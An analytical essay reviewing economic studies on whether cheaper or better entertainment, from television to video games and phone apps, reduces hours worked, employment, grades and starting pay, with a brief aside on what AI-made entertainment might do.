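With both instruments, a 1 percent fall in recreation prices goes with a 0.40 percent fall in hours. In 1990 the older, highly educated group worked 49 percent more hours than the young group without diplomas, and by 2016 the gap had grown to 57 percent. The model predicts a gap of 59 percent in 2016, but only 44 percent without the changes in recreation prices, so cheaper recreation accounts for more than all of the widening.

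This is better evidence than the comparison of countries, but its weak point is that the people who bought televisions in the 1980s were often those whose jobs later disappeared. When Kopytov and colleagues account for how many people in each group worked in manufacturing in 1980, in a simpler version of the analysis, the effect of prices falls from 0.76 to 0.47. The effect is still positive and statistically significant, but such a large drop from one control suggests that others might reduce it further. The comparison also contains less information than its 10,469 combinations of group and place suggest, because recreation prices differ only between 15 groups defined by age and education. Many other things have also happened to young people without diplomas since 1990.

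Annual hours in the young, less-educated group fell only slightly over a quarter of a century, from 1,153 to 1,111, a drop of about 50 minutes a week.

### Hours that fell too early

Working hours in the United States generally fell faster when entertainment was improving more slowly, which suggests that entertainment was not the main reason for the decline. The average working week was about 70 hours in 1830, according to Vandenbroucke's 2006 draft, and had fallen by some ten hours by 1900, before radio and before cinema was a mass pastime. Owen's figures, included in a table by the economic historian Whaples, show that men who were not students worked 58.5 hours a week in 1900, 48.7 in 1929 and 42.4 in 1947, when few households had a television.

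Annual hours worked per American adult, including those without jobs, fell from about 1,750 in 1900 to about 1,200 today. Kopytov and colleagues note that all of the decline came before 1960. At their estimated *τ*, the fall in recreation prices since then should have cut hours by about a tenth. But McGrattan and Rogerson (2004), in *Changes in hours worked, 1950-2000*, found that hours per person stayed roughly constant while work shifted from men to women and from older people to younger ones.

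The flat total does not refute the theory, because people did gain free time. Women took on more paid work but spent less time on housework. Counting both, women's work fell by 8 hours a week between 1965 and 2017, and men's fell by 9.7. But economic leverage depends on paid work, and Americans as a group did not withdraw from paid work during the decades when television spread into American homes.

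The theory fits better for men alone. Their working hours per person have fallen by about 0.25 percent a year since 1979, and Kopytov and colleagues calculate that cheaper recreation can explain about 70 percent of the decline. They argue that pay can't have caused it because men's median earnings hardly changed. However, the calculation takes its *τ* from the comparison of countries, and flat median earnings do not rule out weaker demand for men's labor.

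According to Ramey and Francis, in *A Century of Work and Leisure*, hours per worker fell by almost 16 a week during the twentieth century, but hours per person of working age fell by only five or six, all of it among people aged 14 to 24 and those over 55. People between 25 and 54 work as much as they did in 1900, because women's hours rose as men's fell. School is the obvious explanation for the decline among the young. Fewer than a tenth of 17-year-olds finished high school in 1910, compared with about 60 percent in 1950.

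Entertainment is a more plausible cause among older people. *The Trend in Retirement* (Kopecky 2011) models people who choose when to retire and who need both time and goods to enjoy themselves. In this model, rising wages and cheaper leisure goods together account for more than 87 percent of the increase in retirement among men over 65 between 1850 and 2000, though wages may account for most of that. Public pensions cannot easily explain the early part of the trend. About half of the fall in older men's labor force participation between 1880 and 1990 came before the first Social Security payments in 1940, according to *Economic History of Retirement in the United States* (EH.net). The spread of television provides a sharper test of whether entertainment draws older people out of jobs.

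### Two centuries of working hours worldwide

*Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025) provides a much longer record, covering the whole world from 1800 to 2025. Annual hours per worker fell from about 3,200 to 2,100, and hours per person of working age from 2,100 to 1,300. When output per hour rises by 1 percent, hours fall by about 0.15 percent. Output per hour has risen 24-fold since 1800, which at that rate implies 38 percent fewer hours.

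Their 0.15 includes any effect of cheaper entertainment, because entertainment became cheaper as productivity rose. Even so, it is only about a third of the 0.44 that Kopytov and colleagues attribute to rising pay alone. At 0.44, a 24-fold rise in pay would have cut hours by three quarters. This is another reason to doubt the size of the effects that Kopytov and colleagues estimate, and therefore the claim that recreation was a third as important as income.

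Most of the global decline in working hours took place between 1860 and 1980. Andreescu and colleagues link it to the growth of trade unions and workers' parties, which won shorter hours through legislation and collective bargaining. They call their 0.15 a "political" elasticity because a richer society may want more leisure, but workers had to organize to get it. In a 2006 draft, Vandenbroucke doubts that labor laws mattered much, because hours fell at similar times in different countries and industries, and the laws would have had to change in step to explain this. But labor movements did grow in many countries at around the same time, so the similar timing doesn't settle the question.

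Other trends may also have contributed. In *The Leisure Gains from International Trade*, Velasquez (2024) attributes 7 percent of the fall in hours per worker in rich countries between 1950 and 2014 to growing trade, through the income effect: trade raised incomes, and people chose to work less as they grew richer. Economists estimate such shares in separate models, so they need not add up to 100 percent.

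If Andreescu and colleagues are right about the unions, the largest fall in working hours on record came while workers were gaining influence over employers and the state, and partly because they had the power to insist on shorter hours. Most of them kept their jobs, unlike a man who stops looking for work, who has no employer to bargain with and no union to bargain for him.

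## Time diaries of young men and video games

Time diaries record how much time people gave to entertainment as it became cheaper and what they did less of, which falling prices alone don't show. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), interviewers telephone one person per household and ask what he or she did in the 24 hours before 4 a.m. that day. The survey has run since 2003. Aguiar and colleagues used its diaries from 2004 to 2017 to estimate that better games and computers had reduced the working hours of American men in their twenties by about 2 percent, nearly half of the total fall.

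### More time on games, less on television

Aguiar and colleagues compared men aged 21 to 30 in 2004–7 with men of the same age in 2014–17. They left out full-time students under 25 so that a rise in college attendance would not be mistaken for a decline in work. The table gives average hours per week.

| Activity | 2004–7 | 2014–17 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 38.4 | 36.6 | −1.8 |
| All leisure | 61.1 | 63.4 | +2.3 |
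| Computer leisure | 3.3 | 6.1 | +2.7 |
| Video games (part of computer leisure) | 2.1 | 3.9 | +1.8 |
| Sleep, eating and personal care beyond 7 hours a day | 24.3 | 26.0 | +1.7 |
| Television, films and streaming | 17.4 | 15.8 | −1.6 |
| Socializing | 7.8 | 7.6 | −0.2 |
| Other leisure | 8.3 | 8.0 | −0.3 |

Young men's computer leisure grew by more than their total leisure, so they spent slightly less time on all other leisure combined, even though they had more free time. Extra free time alone is unlikely to produce that pattern. Better games or a change in taste probably also drew young men toward computers.

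The increase was largest among men without jobs, whose computer leisure rose from 5.4 to 12 hours a week, but employed men also added 1.9 hours. Time spent socializing, a category that includes civic and religious activities as well as parties, dates and visits to friends, hardly changed. There is therefore no sign in the diaries that gaming displaced civic life, but a fall in something as rare as going to a public meeting would not show up in such a broad category.

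The survey has no separate code for video games, only one for "playing games", and Aguiar and colleagues concede that the increase they found may have been in board games such as Scrabble. A more serious problem is that the diaries mostly record one activity at a time. If a man scrolls through his phone while watching television, the survey usually records only the television. Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2021) note in the *Online Appendix for "Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men"* that people probably underreport social media for this reason.

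### Extra free time or better games

A man who loses his job has more time to play, so gaming would have risen even if games had stayed as they were in 2004. Aguiar and colleagues therefore needed to know how much of any extra free time young men usually spend on computers. They estimated a leisure Engel curve, which shows how time spent on a pastime changes as total free time grows, just as an ordinary Engel curve shows how spending on something, such as restaurant meals, changes as income grows. The slope of the leisure Engel curve is *β*. When a man gets more free time, it explains as much extra play as the curve predicts, and any increase beyond that means the curve has shifted.

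To measure the slope, researchers need men whose free time differs for reasons unrelated to how much they like games. The Great Recession created such differences because it destroyed more jobs in some industries and states than in others. When the housing market collapsed in a state, builders there suddenly had much more free time than hospital workers elsewhere, but not because they had started to like games more.

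Fewer than a third of the men did any computer leisure on the day they described, so one day's diary is a poor measure of a person's habits. Aguiar and colleagues averaged the diaries of 6,780 young men within 281 groups defined by education, industry, region and period. Groups with 1 percent more free time spent 2.48 percent more time on computer leisure, with a standard error of 0.42. The corresponding figures were 1.19 percent for television, 0.76 percent for sleep, eating and personal care, and 0.46 percent for socializing.

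These estimates would be wrong if the groups with the most free time also liked video games the most. The curve would then be too steep, so Aguiar and colleagues would attribute to free time some gaming that better games had caused, and would underestimate the effect on work. Their estimate would be too high if the men with the most free time liked games less than other men did.

### From more computing to less work

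The calculation uses sleep, eating and personal care as a yardstick, because these have probably not improved much since 2004. Young men spent 6.7 percent more time on them, which Aguiar and colleagues treat as purely a response to having more free time. Computer leisure responds to free time 3.3 times as strongly (2.48 divided by 0.76), so it should have grown by 22.1 percent if computers and games had not improved. It grew by 60.4 percent. (They measure changes in logarithms, so this corresponds to an ordinary increase of about 83 percent.) The rest of the calculation takes three lines:

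growth that free time does not explain = 60.4 − 22.1 = 38.3 percent

rise in the marginal value of leisure = 38.3 × 0.078 / 1.19 = 2.5 percent

fall in hours worked = 2.5 × 0.86 = 2.2 percent

The 0.078 is the share of young men's leisure spent on computers. The 1.19 is *ε*, which measures how strongly free time responds to the value of an hour. Aguiar and colleagues estimated it from how leisure changes with age. Earlier research had estimated what an hour is worth to people at different ages from the money they save by shopping around. Time is most valuable in middle age, when people also take the least leisure.

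The 0.86 is the labor supply elasticity. It is the sum of 0.54 for changes in hours among people who keep their jobs and 0.32 for changes in whether people work at all. Both figures come from the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues' survey of earlier studies.

A fall of 2.2 percent is about 50 minutes a week. Young men's hours actually fell by 4.5 percent, so better computer leisure would account for nearly half of the decline. Older men's hours fell by 1.5 percent, so it would also account for nearly three quarters of the difference between the two groups' declines. The next table gives results for all four groups, in percent, with standard errors in brackets.

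| Group | Growth in computer leisure that free time does not explain | Change in the value of a free hour | Change in hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men 21–30 | 38.3 (14.8) | 2.5 (1.0) | −2.2 (0.9) |
| Men 31–55 | −8.2 (7.3) | −0.3 (0.2) | 0.2 (0.2) |
| Women 21–30 | 32.1 (12.5) | 1.0 (0.4) | −0.8 (0.4) |
| Women 31–55 | 3.8 (5.9) | 0.1 (0.2) | −0.1 (0.1) |

Young women's computer leisure shifted almost as much as young men's, but it took up only 3.6 percent of their free time, so the effect on their work was smaller.

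With a standard error of 0.9, the effect on young men could plausibly lie between about 0.4 and 4 percent, and that range does not account for uncertainty in the 0.86. The fall that the estimate is meant to explain is also uncertain. In the diaries it is 1.8 hours a week, with a standard error of 1.0. The Current Population Survey, in which people report their work over a whole year, shows a steeper fall of 2.7 hours over the same period, and fifty minutes is less than a third of that.

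The 2.2 percent figure also covers only the change in labor supply. If employers respond to a shortage of young workers by raising pay, some of the men will return to work, and actual hours will fall by less. The claim about three quarters of the difference assumes that this does not happen.

The estimate also fits poorly with how the decline happened. Much of the difference between younger and older men came from men who did not work at all for a year, whereas the elasticities imply that better leisure mostly leads men with jobs to work a little less. A 2.5 percent rise in the value of free time, multiplied by 0.32, reduces employment by 0.8 percent. In the diaries, the share of young men with a job fell from 88.3 to 85.5 percent, a drop of 3.2 percent. By these numbers, better games explain about a quarter of the fall in employment. The men who stop working altogether matter most for economic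 leverage.

### How much rests on the model

*Explaining the Decline in the US Employment-to-Population Ratio* (Abraham and Kearney, 2020) reviews possible causes of the fall in American employment since 1999. It discusses the 2017 version of the research on young men, which attributed 23 to 46 percent of the fall in their working hours to better games. (That version predicted a fall in hours of 1.5 to 3 percent, according to Quartz's *Young men are working a lot less*.) Abraham and Kearney consider the idea worth taking seriously, but object that the numbers rest on "a good many unverifiable modeling assumptions". Better games reached the whole country at about the same time, so nobody can compare places that had them with places that did not.

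Aguiar and colleagues considered using the arrival of broadband internet, which made online games possible, for such a comparison. But every metropolitan area already had high-speed internet by 2000, before the diaries began. They had to infer how much games had improved from the time men spent on them, and then infer the effect on work from that estimate rather than observe it directly.

Aguiar and colleagues tested how much the answer depends on their choices. Their baseline assumes that people do not tire of leisure as a whole any faster than they tire of the separate pastimes in it. When they try other plausible values for this assumption, the fall in hours ranges from 1.5 to 5.2 percent. When they use all other leisure combined as the benchmark instead of sleep, the fall is 3.4 percent.

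They also estimated the improvement from prices instead of diaries. Adjusted for quality, computers and games became 13.3 percent cheaper each year relative to other goods. Households spent $464 a year on them, and the average adult used them for 127 hours a year, time worth $1,711 at typical pay after tax. Someone who is only just willing to pay for an upgrade must expect it to improve their computer time by 13.3 percent times the ratio of $464 to $1,711, or about 3.6 percent a year. The baseline calculation implies only about 1.5 percent. At the faster rate, games would have reduced young men's working hours by 3.5 to 5.2 percent, and the upper end of that range exceeds the total decline. But the spending is for a household and the hours are for one person, so 3.6 percent is probably too high.

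The effect remains under all of these alternatives, but they share the same basic model. In that model, any growth in gaming beyond what free time explains counts as an improvement in games, and any such improvement makes young men less willing to work.

### Why older men did not play more

Older men could buy the same consoles, but their computer leisure stayed at 2.1 hours a week. Aguiar and colleagues point out that computer leisure is less of a luxury for older men, with a slope of 1.44. That explains why a given improvement would affect their work less, but not why their computer time didn't rise. The baseline figures for young men imply that computer leisure improved by about 20 percent between the two periods. The same improvement should have put older men's computer time roughly 14 percent above what free time alone would predict. It was instead 8 percent below, a gap of about three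 standard errors.

Abraham and Kearney suggest that social norms may have changed. Perhaps it has become more acceptable for a man of 24 to be out of work, live with his parents and play games, while a man of 45 would still be ashamed to. The model would attribute this change to better technology, but which of the two was the cause matters for forecasts about AI. If better games kept young men at home, further improvements may keep more there. If a loss of stigma did, the quality of the entertainment may matter much less.

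Kimbrough (2019), in *Xboxes and Ex-workers*, used the same diaries to test whether norms had changed. If it had become acceptable to keep gaming to a later age, men born later should do so. He found that 23-year-olds born after 1985 played about as much as 21-year-olds born between 1982 and 1985. By age 25, the difference between the generations had shrunk. Better technology alone should have raised gaming at every age. But younger men may also have grown up with online games and become good at them, which would produce a similar pattern without any change in stigma.

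Young men's gaming time differs even more clearly by living arrangement. In 2004–6, they played about two hours a week whether or not they lived with their parents. By 2015–17, those living with their parents played more than six hours and the others less than three. Kimbrough found no such split among young women, although they too had become more likely to live with their parents.

Citing the 2017 version of the research, Abraham and Kearney report that the share of jobless young men living with a parent or close relative rose from 46 percent in 2000–3 to 67 percent in 2012–15. A man may move home because he can't find work and then play games because he is at home, or he may stay at home because he likes the games. Both probably happen, but the diaries cover only one day per person, so they can't be used to tell how often each does.

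### Television and the men who had just left work

Kimbrough also found that young men cut their time on television, films and streaming by more than they increased their gaming, so their total screen time, excluding other computer use, fell slightly. If games only replaced television, they would give men little reason to work less.

Aguiar and colleagues tested whether television and computer leisure are close substitutes. On days with major televised sport, such as the Olympics or the football playoffs, people watched 10.8 more minutes of television. They did not cut their computer leisure, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a cut of more than two minutes. Groups of young men who spent more time on computers also spent a larger share of their remaining leisure on television. These results show that televised sport does not displace gaming on the same day. They are weaker evidence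 about substitution over a decade, in which a boy might grow up with a console instead of cable television.

A more direct test is whether men who had recently stopped working played a lot, as they should if they had left work because of games. The survey's participants had described their employment two to five months earlier, so Kimbrough could identify men who had a job then but not when they filled in the diary. Between 2010 and 2017, employed men in their twenties played for an average of 3 hours a week, and men who had recently left work played for between 4.1 and 5.5 hours, depending on what they were doing at the time of the diary. The differences from employed men were not statistically significant. Among men outside the labor force, those who had recently left a job played for 4.1 hours and the rest for 10.4.

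Recent leavers would be expected to play more because they have more time. Jobless young men have about 50% more leisure than employed ones. The Engel curve for video games has a slope of about 2.4, so the extra leisure alone should raise gaming from 3 hours to about 8. Recent leavers played less than that.

A flatter curve fits the recent leavers better. When Aguiar and colleagues compare each industry only with itself, and treat men who have had no job for a year as a separate industry, the slope for video games falls to 1.37, which would put the recent leavers at about 5 hours. Much of the steepness therefore seems to come from men who had been out of work for a long time. The flatter curve also increases the estimated effect on work. If free time explains less of the growth in gaming, more of that growth is attributed to improvements in games, and the value of a free hour rises by 3.1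 percent instead of 2.5.

Kimbrough concludes that men probably left work for reasons other than gaming. This is convincing for most of them. But Aguiar and colleagues' figures imply that games reduced employment by less than 1 percent over a decade, and most people who lose or leave a job in any few months do so for other reasons, so a small sample of recent leavers could easily miss the effect. It would also miss men who never took a first job and men who began to play heavily only after months at home. The 10.4 hours among men who had been out of work for longer could mean that some began to play heavily after months at home, but it could equally mean that the keenest players are the slowest to return to work.

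### Weak demand for workers

The economist Dean Baker objected to the video game explanation because employment had fallen even more sharply among less-educated women, who play much less. He blamed weak demand for workers, which he attributed to cuts in the government's budget deficit.

Abraham and Kearney's figures for 1999 to 2018 partly support him. Among people aged 25 to 34 who finished high school but had no college education, employment fell by 6.9 percentage points for both sexes. Among those aged 35 to 44, it fell by 9 points for women and 5.3 for men. Video games are very unlikely to have caused the fall among women, and whatever did cause it may also have affected men. Across all levels of education, however, employment of men aged 25 to 34 fell from 89.9 to 85.7 percent, while that of women the same age hardly changed, partly because many more women had degrees by 2018.

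Abraham and Kearney think competition from Chinese imports and the spread of industrial robots are the most important measurable causes of falling employment within age groups. They list leisure technology among the possible causes with too little evidence to draw a conclusion.

International comparison also weakens the case that video games reduced young men's employment. According to The Week's *The great video game scare of 2017*, the share of young American men with a job fell by about 10 percentage points between 2000 and 2016, while the share in Japan, where games are also popular, rose slightly. Better games do not reduce employment everywhere, although stronger demand for young workers in Japan could have hidden a small effect.

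Aguiar and colleagues accept that labor demand matters, and they applied their method to the recession to show that it does not attribute every lost hour of work to games. Between 2007–8 and 2009–10, young men's working time fell by nearly four hours a week, or about 10 percent, while their computer leisure rose by an hour. They calculate that improvements in computer leisure explain only about a tenth of the fall in working time.

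This makes the method more credible but also creates a difficulty. The gap between younger and older men's hours began to open before the recession and widened substantially during it. If better games explain little of what happened in those years, it is surprising that they would explain nearly three quarters of the gap over the whole period. Young workers often suffer most when firms stop hiring, so an obvious alternative explanation is that the recession had a lasting effect on men who were just starting out.

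The behavior of jobless men after the recession also suggests that many of them wanted work. The Manhattan Institute's *More Gaming Doesn't Mean Less Work* cites figures from an earlier version of the research. Between 2004–7 and 2012–15, the time young men without jobs spent on video games rose by 2.5 hours a week, but their time on job search and education rose by 4.7 hours and their total leisure fell by 4.8 hours. The recession had presumably added many men to this group who wanted jobs.

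### Since 2017

Time spent gaming has continued to grow. Americans aged 15 and over spent 37 minutes a day on games and computer leisure in 2025, up from 25 minutes in 2015, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. People aged 20 to 24 averaged 7.6 hours a week and those aged 25 to 34 averaged 6.4. In 2014–17, men and women aged 21 to 30 averaged about 4.4 hours. The newer figures include full-time students, who tend to play more, but students are unlikely to account for the whole increase. Part of the increase came during the pandemic, with average play among men aged 15 to 24 rising from 1.08 hours a day in 2019 to 1.82 in 2022.

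Men of all ages spent 48 minutes a day on games and computer leisure in 2025, up from 42 in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 11A. Time spent in leisure and sports activities* for that year. Women spent 28 minutes in 2025.

It is less clear whether young men now work less. The annual hours of men aged 21 to 30 rose between 2011 and 2018, while games were still improving, but remained well below their 2007 level. In 2025, men aged 25 to 34 spent 34.7 hours a week on work, commuting and job search, compared with 37.4 hours in 2014–17 for the men aged 21 to 30 whom Aguiar and colleagues studied. Education does not explain the difference, since both groups spent about three hours a week on it, and neither does age, since the older group would normally work more.

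That may indicate a further decline, but one year of diaries is weak evidence. Only about 6,100 people of all ages took part in 2025, and a government shutdown stopped the interviews for six weeks. Estimates for a single age group can also change considerably from year to year. People aged 25 to 34 had 4.5 hours of leisure a day in 2025, up from 4.26 the year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in leisure and sports in 2024* (2025). Those aged 20 to 24 had 4.67 hours in both years.

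*How NEETs spend their time* (O'Rourke, 2026) reports that 12 percent of American men aged 16 to 24 are not in work, school or training, compared with 13 percent of women. Men and women in this group spend their time very differently. In 2021–24, the women spent 3.5 hours a day on housework, errands and caring for others, while the men spent 1.9. The men had 7.8 hours of leisure a day, up from 7 in 2003–6, and spent about two hours a day more on games than the women did.

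Young men who were not working, studying or training spent 7.8 waking hours a day alone, compared with 5.6 among those who were. Time alone has grown in both groups, so leaving work cannot be the only cause. The diaries count a man as alone when nobody is physically with him, so some of those hours may have been spent playing games online with friends.

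## Natural experiments on television, apps and employment

Television reached the United States one city at a time, unlike better video games. People in a city with a station could watch it while people in similar cities could not yet, so economists can compare the two groups to see whether better entertainment led people to work less.

### American television stations and retirement

In *Labor Supply and Entertainment Innovations*, Fenton and Koenig (2025) studied the television stations that opened in the 1940s and 1950s. They combined data on television signals with work histories from US Social Security records. Regulators controlled the rollout, so the date a town got television did not depend only on how much its residents wanted it.

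Studies of this kind compare changes in employment. Suppose the share of adults with jobs fell from 60 to 58 percent in one town after a television station opened, and from 55 to 54 percent over the same period in a town without television. The share fell by one point more in the first town, so the estimated effect of television is a one-point reduction in employment. The first town's higher starting share doesn't affect the estimate. National changes, such as more generous pensions, mostly cancel out because they affect both towns. The comparison would mislead if something else that reduced employment, such as factory closures, tended to happen in the same places and years as station openings.

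Fenton and Koenig estimate that a television station launch lowered the probability of working by about 0.3 percentage points, mainly because older people retired. According to the American Economic Association's *Entertainment technology and work behavior* (2025), retirement rates rose by 0.25 percentage points, bringing retirement forward by about two months on average. The effect on employment grew in the years after a launch. Among people under 50, the estimated effect was about a third as large as among older people and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

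Fenton and Koenig's abstract gives the 0.3-point fall in employment for everyone, while the American Economic Association gives it for people over 50. If older people's employment fell by 0.3 points and younger people's by 0.1, the overall fall must be between the two. Either way, the effect of one television station is small.

The two-month average could mean that everyone retired two months early, or that one worker in twelve retired two years early and the rest changed nothing. The estimate covers only whether people worked at all, so it would not count a change by someone who kept a job but stopped volunteering for Saturday shifts.

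Fenton and Koenig conclude that new entertainment has affected overall trends in labor supply less than earlier calibrated models suggest. Aguiar and colleagues' figures imply that better computer leisure reduced young men's employment by about 0.7 percentage points over a decade, roughly seven times the estimated effect of one television station on people under 50. One station is a smaller improvement than a decade of better computer leisure, and many viewers later had several stations. But young men still spend far more time watching screens than playing games, so it is odd that television had such a small effect on employment.

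Part of the answer may be that people tire of television faster than of computing. By Aguiar and colleagues' estimates for young men, a 1 percent improvement in a pastime that takes up a tenth of free time raises the value of a free hour by 0.16 percent for computing but only 0.035 percent for television. These estimates are recent, though, and people getting their first television may have tired of it more slowly.

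Television affected mainly older workers, while better computers affected young men but not older men. Many people in both groups could live without wages. A 64-year-old might have a pension, and a 23-year-old might have a room at his parents' house. A 40-year-old man with a family to support would have needed much better entertainment than a single television channel before he gave up his job.

### The United Kingdom's switch to digital television

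Between 2008 and 2012, the United Kingdom replaced its analogue television signal with a digital one. Engineers upgraded the transmitters at different times in different regions, and on the day of the upgrade the number of channels available through an ordinary aerial rose from 5 to 40. The schedule depended on the physical features of transmitters built in the 1960s and 1970s, so it probably had little to do with local job markets. Nieto Castro (2025), in *Television and the Labor Supply*, compared people across more than 40,000 small areas and found that the switch raised employment, mainly because more mothers took part-time jobs.

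The working-paper version, *Television and the Labour Supply* (Nieto Castro, 2020), uses an annual survey that followed about 40,000 people from 2009 to 2014. The probability of having a job rose by 0.6 percentage points overall and by a little over 2 points among mothers. It did not change significantly among fathers or adults without children at home.

Several patterns suggest that the effect came more through the children than through the adults' own viewing. It was larger for parents living without a partner, grew with the number of children, and appeared only among parents of children aged five to nine. Mothers also did 44 minutes less housework a week, from an average of 16.8 hours, while fathers' housework did not change significantly. The published article also reports that children watched more television. Nieto Castro concludes that television kept children busy, giving their mothers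 more time for paid work.

Nieto Castro also examined whether the new channels had changed people's views about working women. The mix of programs people watched and their answers on whether husbands should earn the money hardly changed. But people became less likely to agree that families suffer when a mother works full-time, which fits the idea that looking after children had become easier.

The result holds up under some demanding checks. Employment was not already rising before an area switched. The estimate also remains after allowing for separate yearly changes in each of 408 local authorities, which matters because the switchover coincided with a recession that hit some places harder than others. Nieto Castro also found no significant effect among people without a television, but that group is so small that the estimate would probably be imprecise whether or not there was an effect.

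I find the size of the effect harder to accept than its direction. Most British homes already had digital television through satellite, cable or a set-top box, and Nieto Castro puts the number of people who gained it at "more than 10 million", in a country of about 63 million. If mothers were typical and only those who gained digital television responded, employment among them would have had to rise by about 14 points to produce an average rise of 2.2 points. I doubt that extra channels did that. Some homes may have had digital television in the living room and gained it in a child's bedroom, which would lower the 14-point figure, but probably not enough to make it plausible.

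Forty-four minutes is also too little time for even a small part-time job. Housework is probably a poor measure of what changed, because a mother who no longer has to watch a seven-year-old can answer customers' emails while doing just as much cleaning.

The lack of an effect on other adults is more relevant to withdrawal from work. Television viewing rose by about 10 percent during the switchover, yet adults without children at home were no less likely to have a job. Adults reported reading less often, but they slept, commuted, played sport and visited friends as much as before. However, men without children at home became somewhat more likely to be self-employed and less likely to hold full-time contracts.

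### Why the effects have opposite signs

Television raises a person's reservation wage, the lowest wage at which they would take a job, by making their free time more enjoyable. It can also lower that wage by making children easier to look after.

Suppose a mother could earn £8 an hour. An hour at home is worth £5 to her, and childcare costs her £4, so she needs at least £9 and turns the job down. Better television makes her hour at home worth £5.20, but it also keeps the children quiet enough that a neighbor will mind them for £2. She now needs only £7.20 and takes the job.

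Only the first effect applies to a 63-year-old man with the same job offer but no small children. If an hour at home was worth £7.90 to him and the same improvement in television adds 20 pence, raising it to £8.10, he stops working.

The effect on total employment then depends on how many people of each kind are close to changing their minds. Many older workers in the United States in the 1950s evidently were, while far fewer mothers of young children there had or expected paid jobs than in Britain in 2010. The American estimate for people under 50 also combines everyone in that age range, so a small rise among mothers could have offset a small fall among others, but we can't tell from the combined figure whether it did.

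The American change was also larger. A new station could bring television to a household that had only had radio, whereas British viewers went from five channels to forty. The British adults without children at home include many people close to retirement, and there is no sign that they stopped work as Americans had. This suggests that television drew people into retirement when it was new and that adding channels later did much less.

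Deciding which case is the better guide to AI-made entertainment takes judgment. People already have more video than they could ever watch, so AI-made video seems closer to the British channels. An AI companion or a game that responds to whatever the player says might be as different from existing entertainment as television was from radio. AI that keeps children safely occupied could also lead some parents to take jobs.

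### Television and test scores

Watching more television might have led children to learn less and to earn less as adults. Nieto Castro cites a 2012 study by Landhuis and colleagues, which found that people who watched more television as children were more likely to be unemployed as adults. This correlation may not be causal, because children who watch a lot of television may differ from others in many other ways.

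The switchover allows a better test. *Television and Academic Achievement* (Nieto Castro, 2025) compares more than 32,000 small areas using the records of all pupils in state schools in England. Test scores rose after the switch, and the gains came from economically disadvantaged pupils. Among these pupils, television replaced kinds of socializing associated with risky behavior.

The effect of entertainment on learning depends on what it replaces. A teenager may do better at school if watching films replaces drinking in a park, but worse if it replaces homework.

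### Phones and games at a Chinese university

*Digital Distractions with Peer Influence* (Barwick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the phone use and grades of 6,430 students at a mid-tier university in southern China, and the starting pay of those who had found jobs. The students spent an average of 93 hours a month on phone apps, including 33 on social media, 22 on video and 12 on games. App use varied widely, with a standard deviation of 108 hours.

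Students who play a lot may have lower grades because they were already struggling. Barwick and colleagues therefore used two events, unrelated to the university, that changed how much students played.

In September 2020, a Chinese company released *Yuanshen* (*Genshin Impact* in English), which became the most popular game in the country. Students who had used their phones heavily before university then increased their use more than light users did. If their grades also fell relative to light users' grades at that point, the game is a likely cause.

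The other event was a government restriction that, from late 2019, barred people under 18 from playing online games between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m., or for more than 90 minutes on weekdays. Only 8 percent of the students were under 18, but many had younger friends from home, and people often play these games in groups. Students with more underage friends cut back when the rule took effect. The difference faded after about seven months as the friends turned 18.

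*Yuanshen* came out during the pandemic, when heavy phone users might have done worse for other reasons. But the restriction began before the pandemic, and it reduced gaming. Phone location data show that after the game's release the average student reached the study halls 18 minutes later and returned to the dormitory 23 minutes earlier. After the restriction, students with an average number of underage friends arrived 17 minutes earlier and returned 20 minutes later. I find these opposite shifts the most convincing part of the study.

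Barwick and colleagues use both events to estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in app use lowers grades in required courses by 0.7 points on a 100-point scale, where the average is 78. For games alone, the drop is 1.1 points. They describe the 0.7-point drop as 36 percent of a standard deviation of grades within a single major and year group, but it is only about 11 percent of the standard deviation across the whole university.

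### Roommates

The university assigns roommates at random, usually four to a room, so students do not choose whether they live with heavy gamers. A one-standard-deviation increase in roommates' app use raises a student's own use by 5.8 percent, although that estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. The figure for games is 10.7 percent, with stronger statistical support. Roommates' current behavior seems to matter more than what kind of people they are, since their habits before university have little further influence after accounting for their current phone use.

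Roommates' phone use also lowers a student's grades by 0.45 points. Very little of this drop comes from the student playing more. The rest may come from noise in the room or less studying together. Grades in physical education, which students don't earn in the dormitory, show no such effect.

Barwick and colleagues note that Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner (2008) found a similar effect. Students did worse if a randomly assigned roommate brought a games console to campus. The models in the earlier sections assume that one person's entertainment affects others only through wages or economic growth, but students who share a room with a gamer can do worse even if they don't play themselves.

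### From phone use to starting pay

The 2,812 graduates whose pay is known earned an average of 5,377 yuan a month in their first jobs. Barwick and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in app use at university lowers starting pay by 2.3 percent, which is about 125 yuan, or $18, a month. They estimate that the same increase in roommates' app use lowers a student's starting pay by about 1 percent.

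Grades explain only about a third of the effect of gaming on pay. In a survey, heavier app users had fewer professional certificates and had applied for fewer jobs, which may explain some of the rest. But only 24 percent of students answered the survey, and its findings are simple correlations.

The evidence on pay is weaker than the evidence on grades. Barwick and colleagues could follow each student's grades from one semester to the next, but they saw starting pay only once, so they had to compare one student with another. They adjusted for entrance exam scores, parents' housing wealth, phone use before university and an estimate of ability based on grades. They used the game's release and the restriction to predict how much each student would use apps. The F-statistic for gaming, which measures how well this prediction works, is 14 in the analysis of grades and 4,625 in the analysis of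 pay. Two outside events could hardly predict students' gaming that well, so the prediction probably also reflects their settled habits. If so, the result for pay is closer to a careful correlation than to a natural experiment.

The 2.3 percent loss of pay also depends on an approximation. The model relates pay to the logarithm of hours, and Barwick and colleagues treat a 117 percent increase in hours as an increase of 1.17 in the logarithm. The exact increase is 0.77, which would reduce the loss of pay to about 1.5 percent and the effect on grades from 0.7 points to about 0.5.

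Even a loss of 1.5 or 2.3 percent is comparable to the effect of better entertainment on willingness to work. Aguiar and colleagues estimate that a decade of better games reduced young men's hours as much as a 2.5 percent pay cut would have. A student who more than doubles his phone use may face a real pay cut almost as large. The two effects could add up, because he would value his free time more and earn less by giving it up, though the income effect of lower pay would push him to work more.

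The study cannot show whether heavy users were less likely to work at all. Barwick and colleagues looked at unemployment, but only 7 percent of graduates had neither a job nor a place on a postgraduate course, and the estimates were too noisy to be useful. Pay in a first job may also be a poor predictor of pay at 35.

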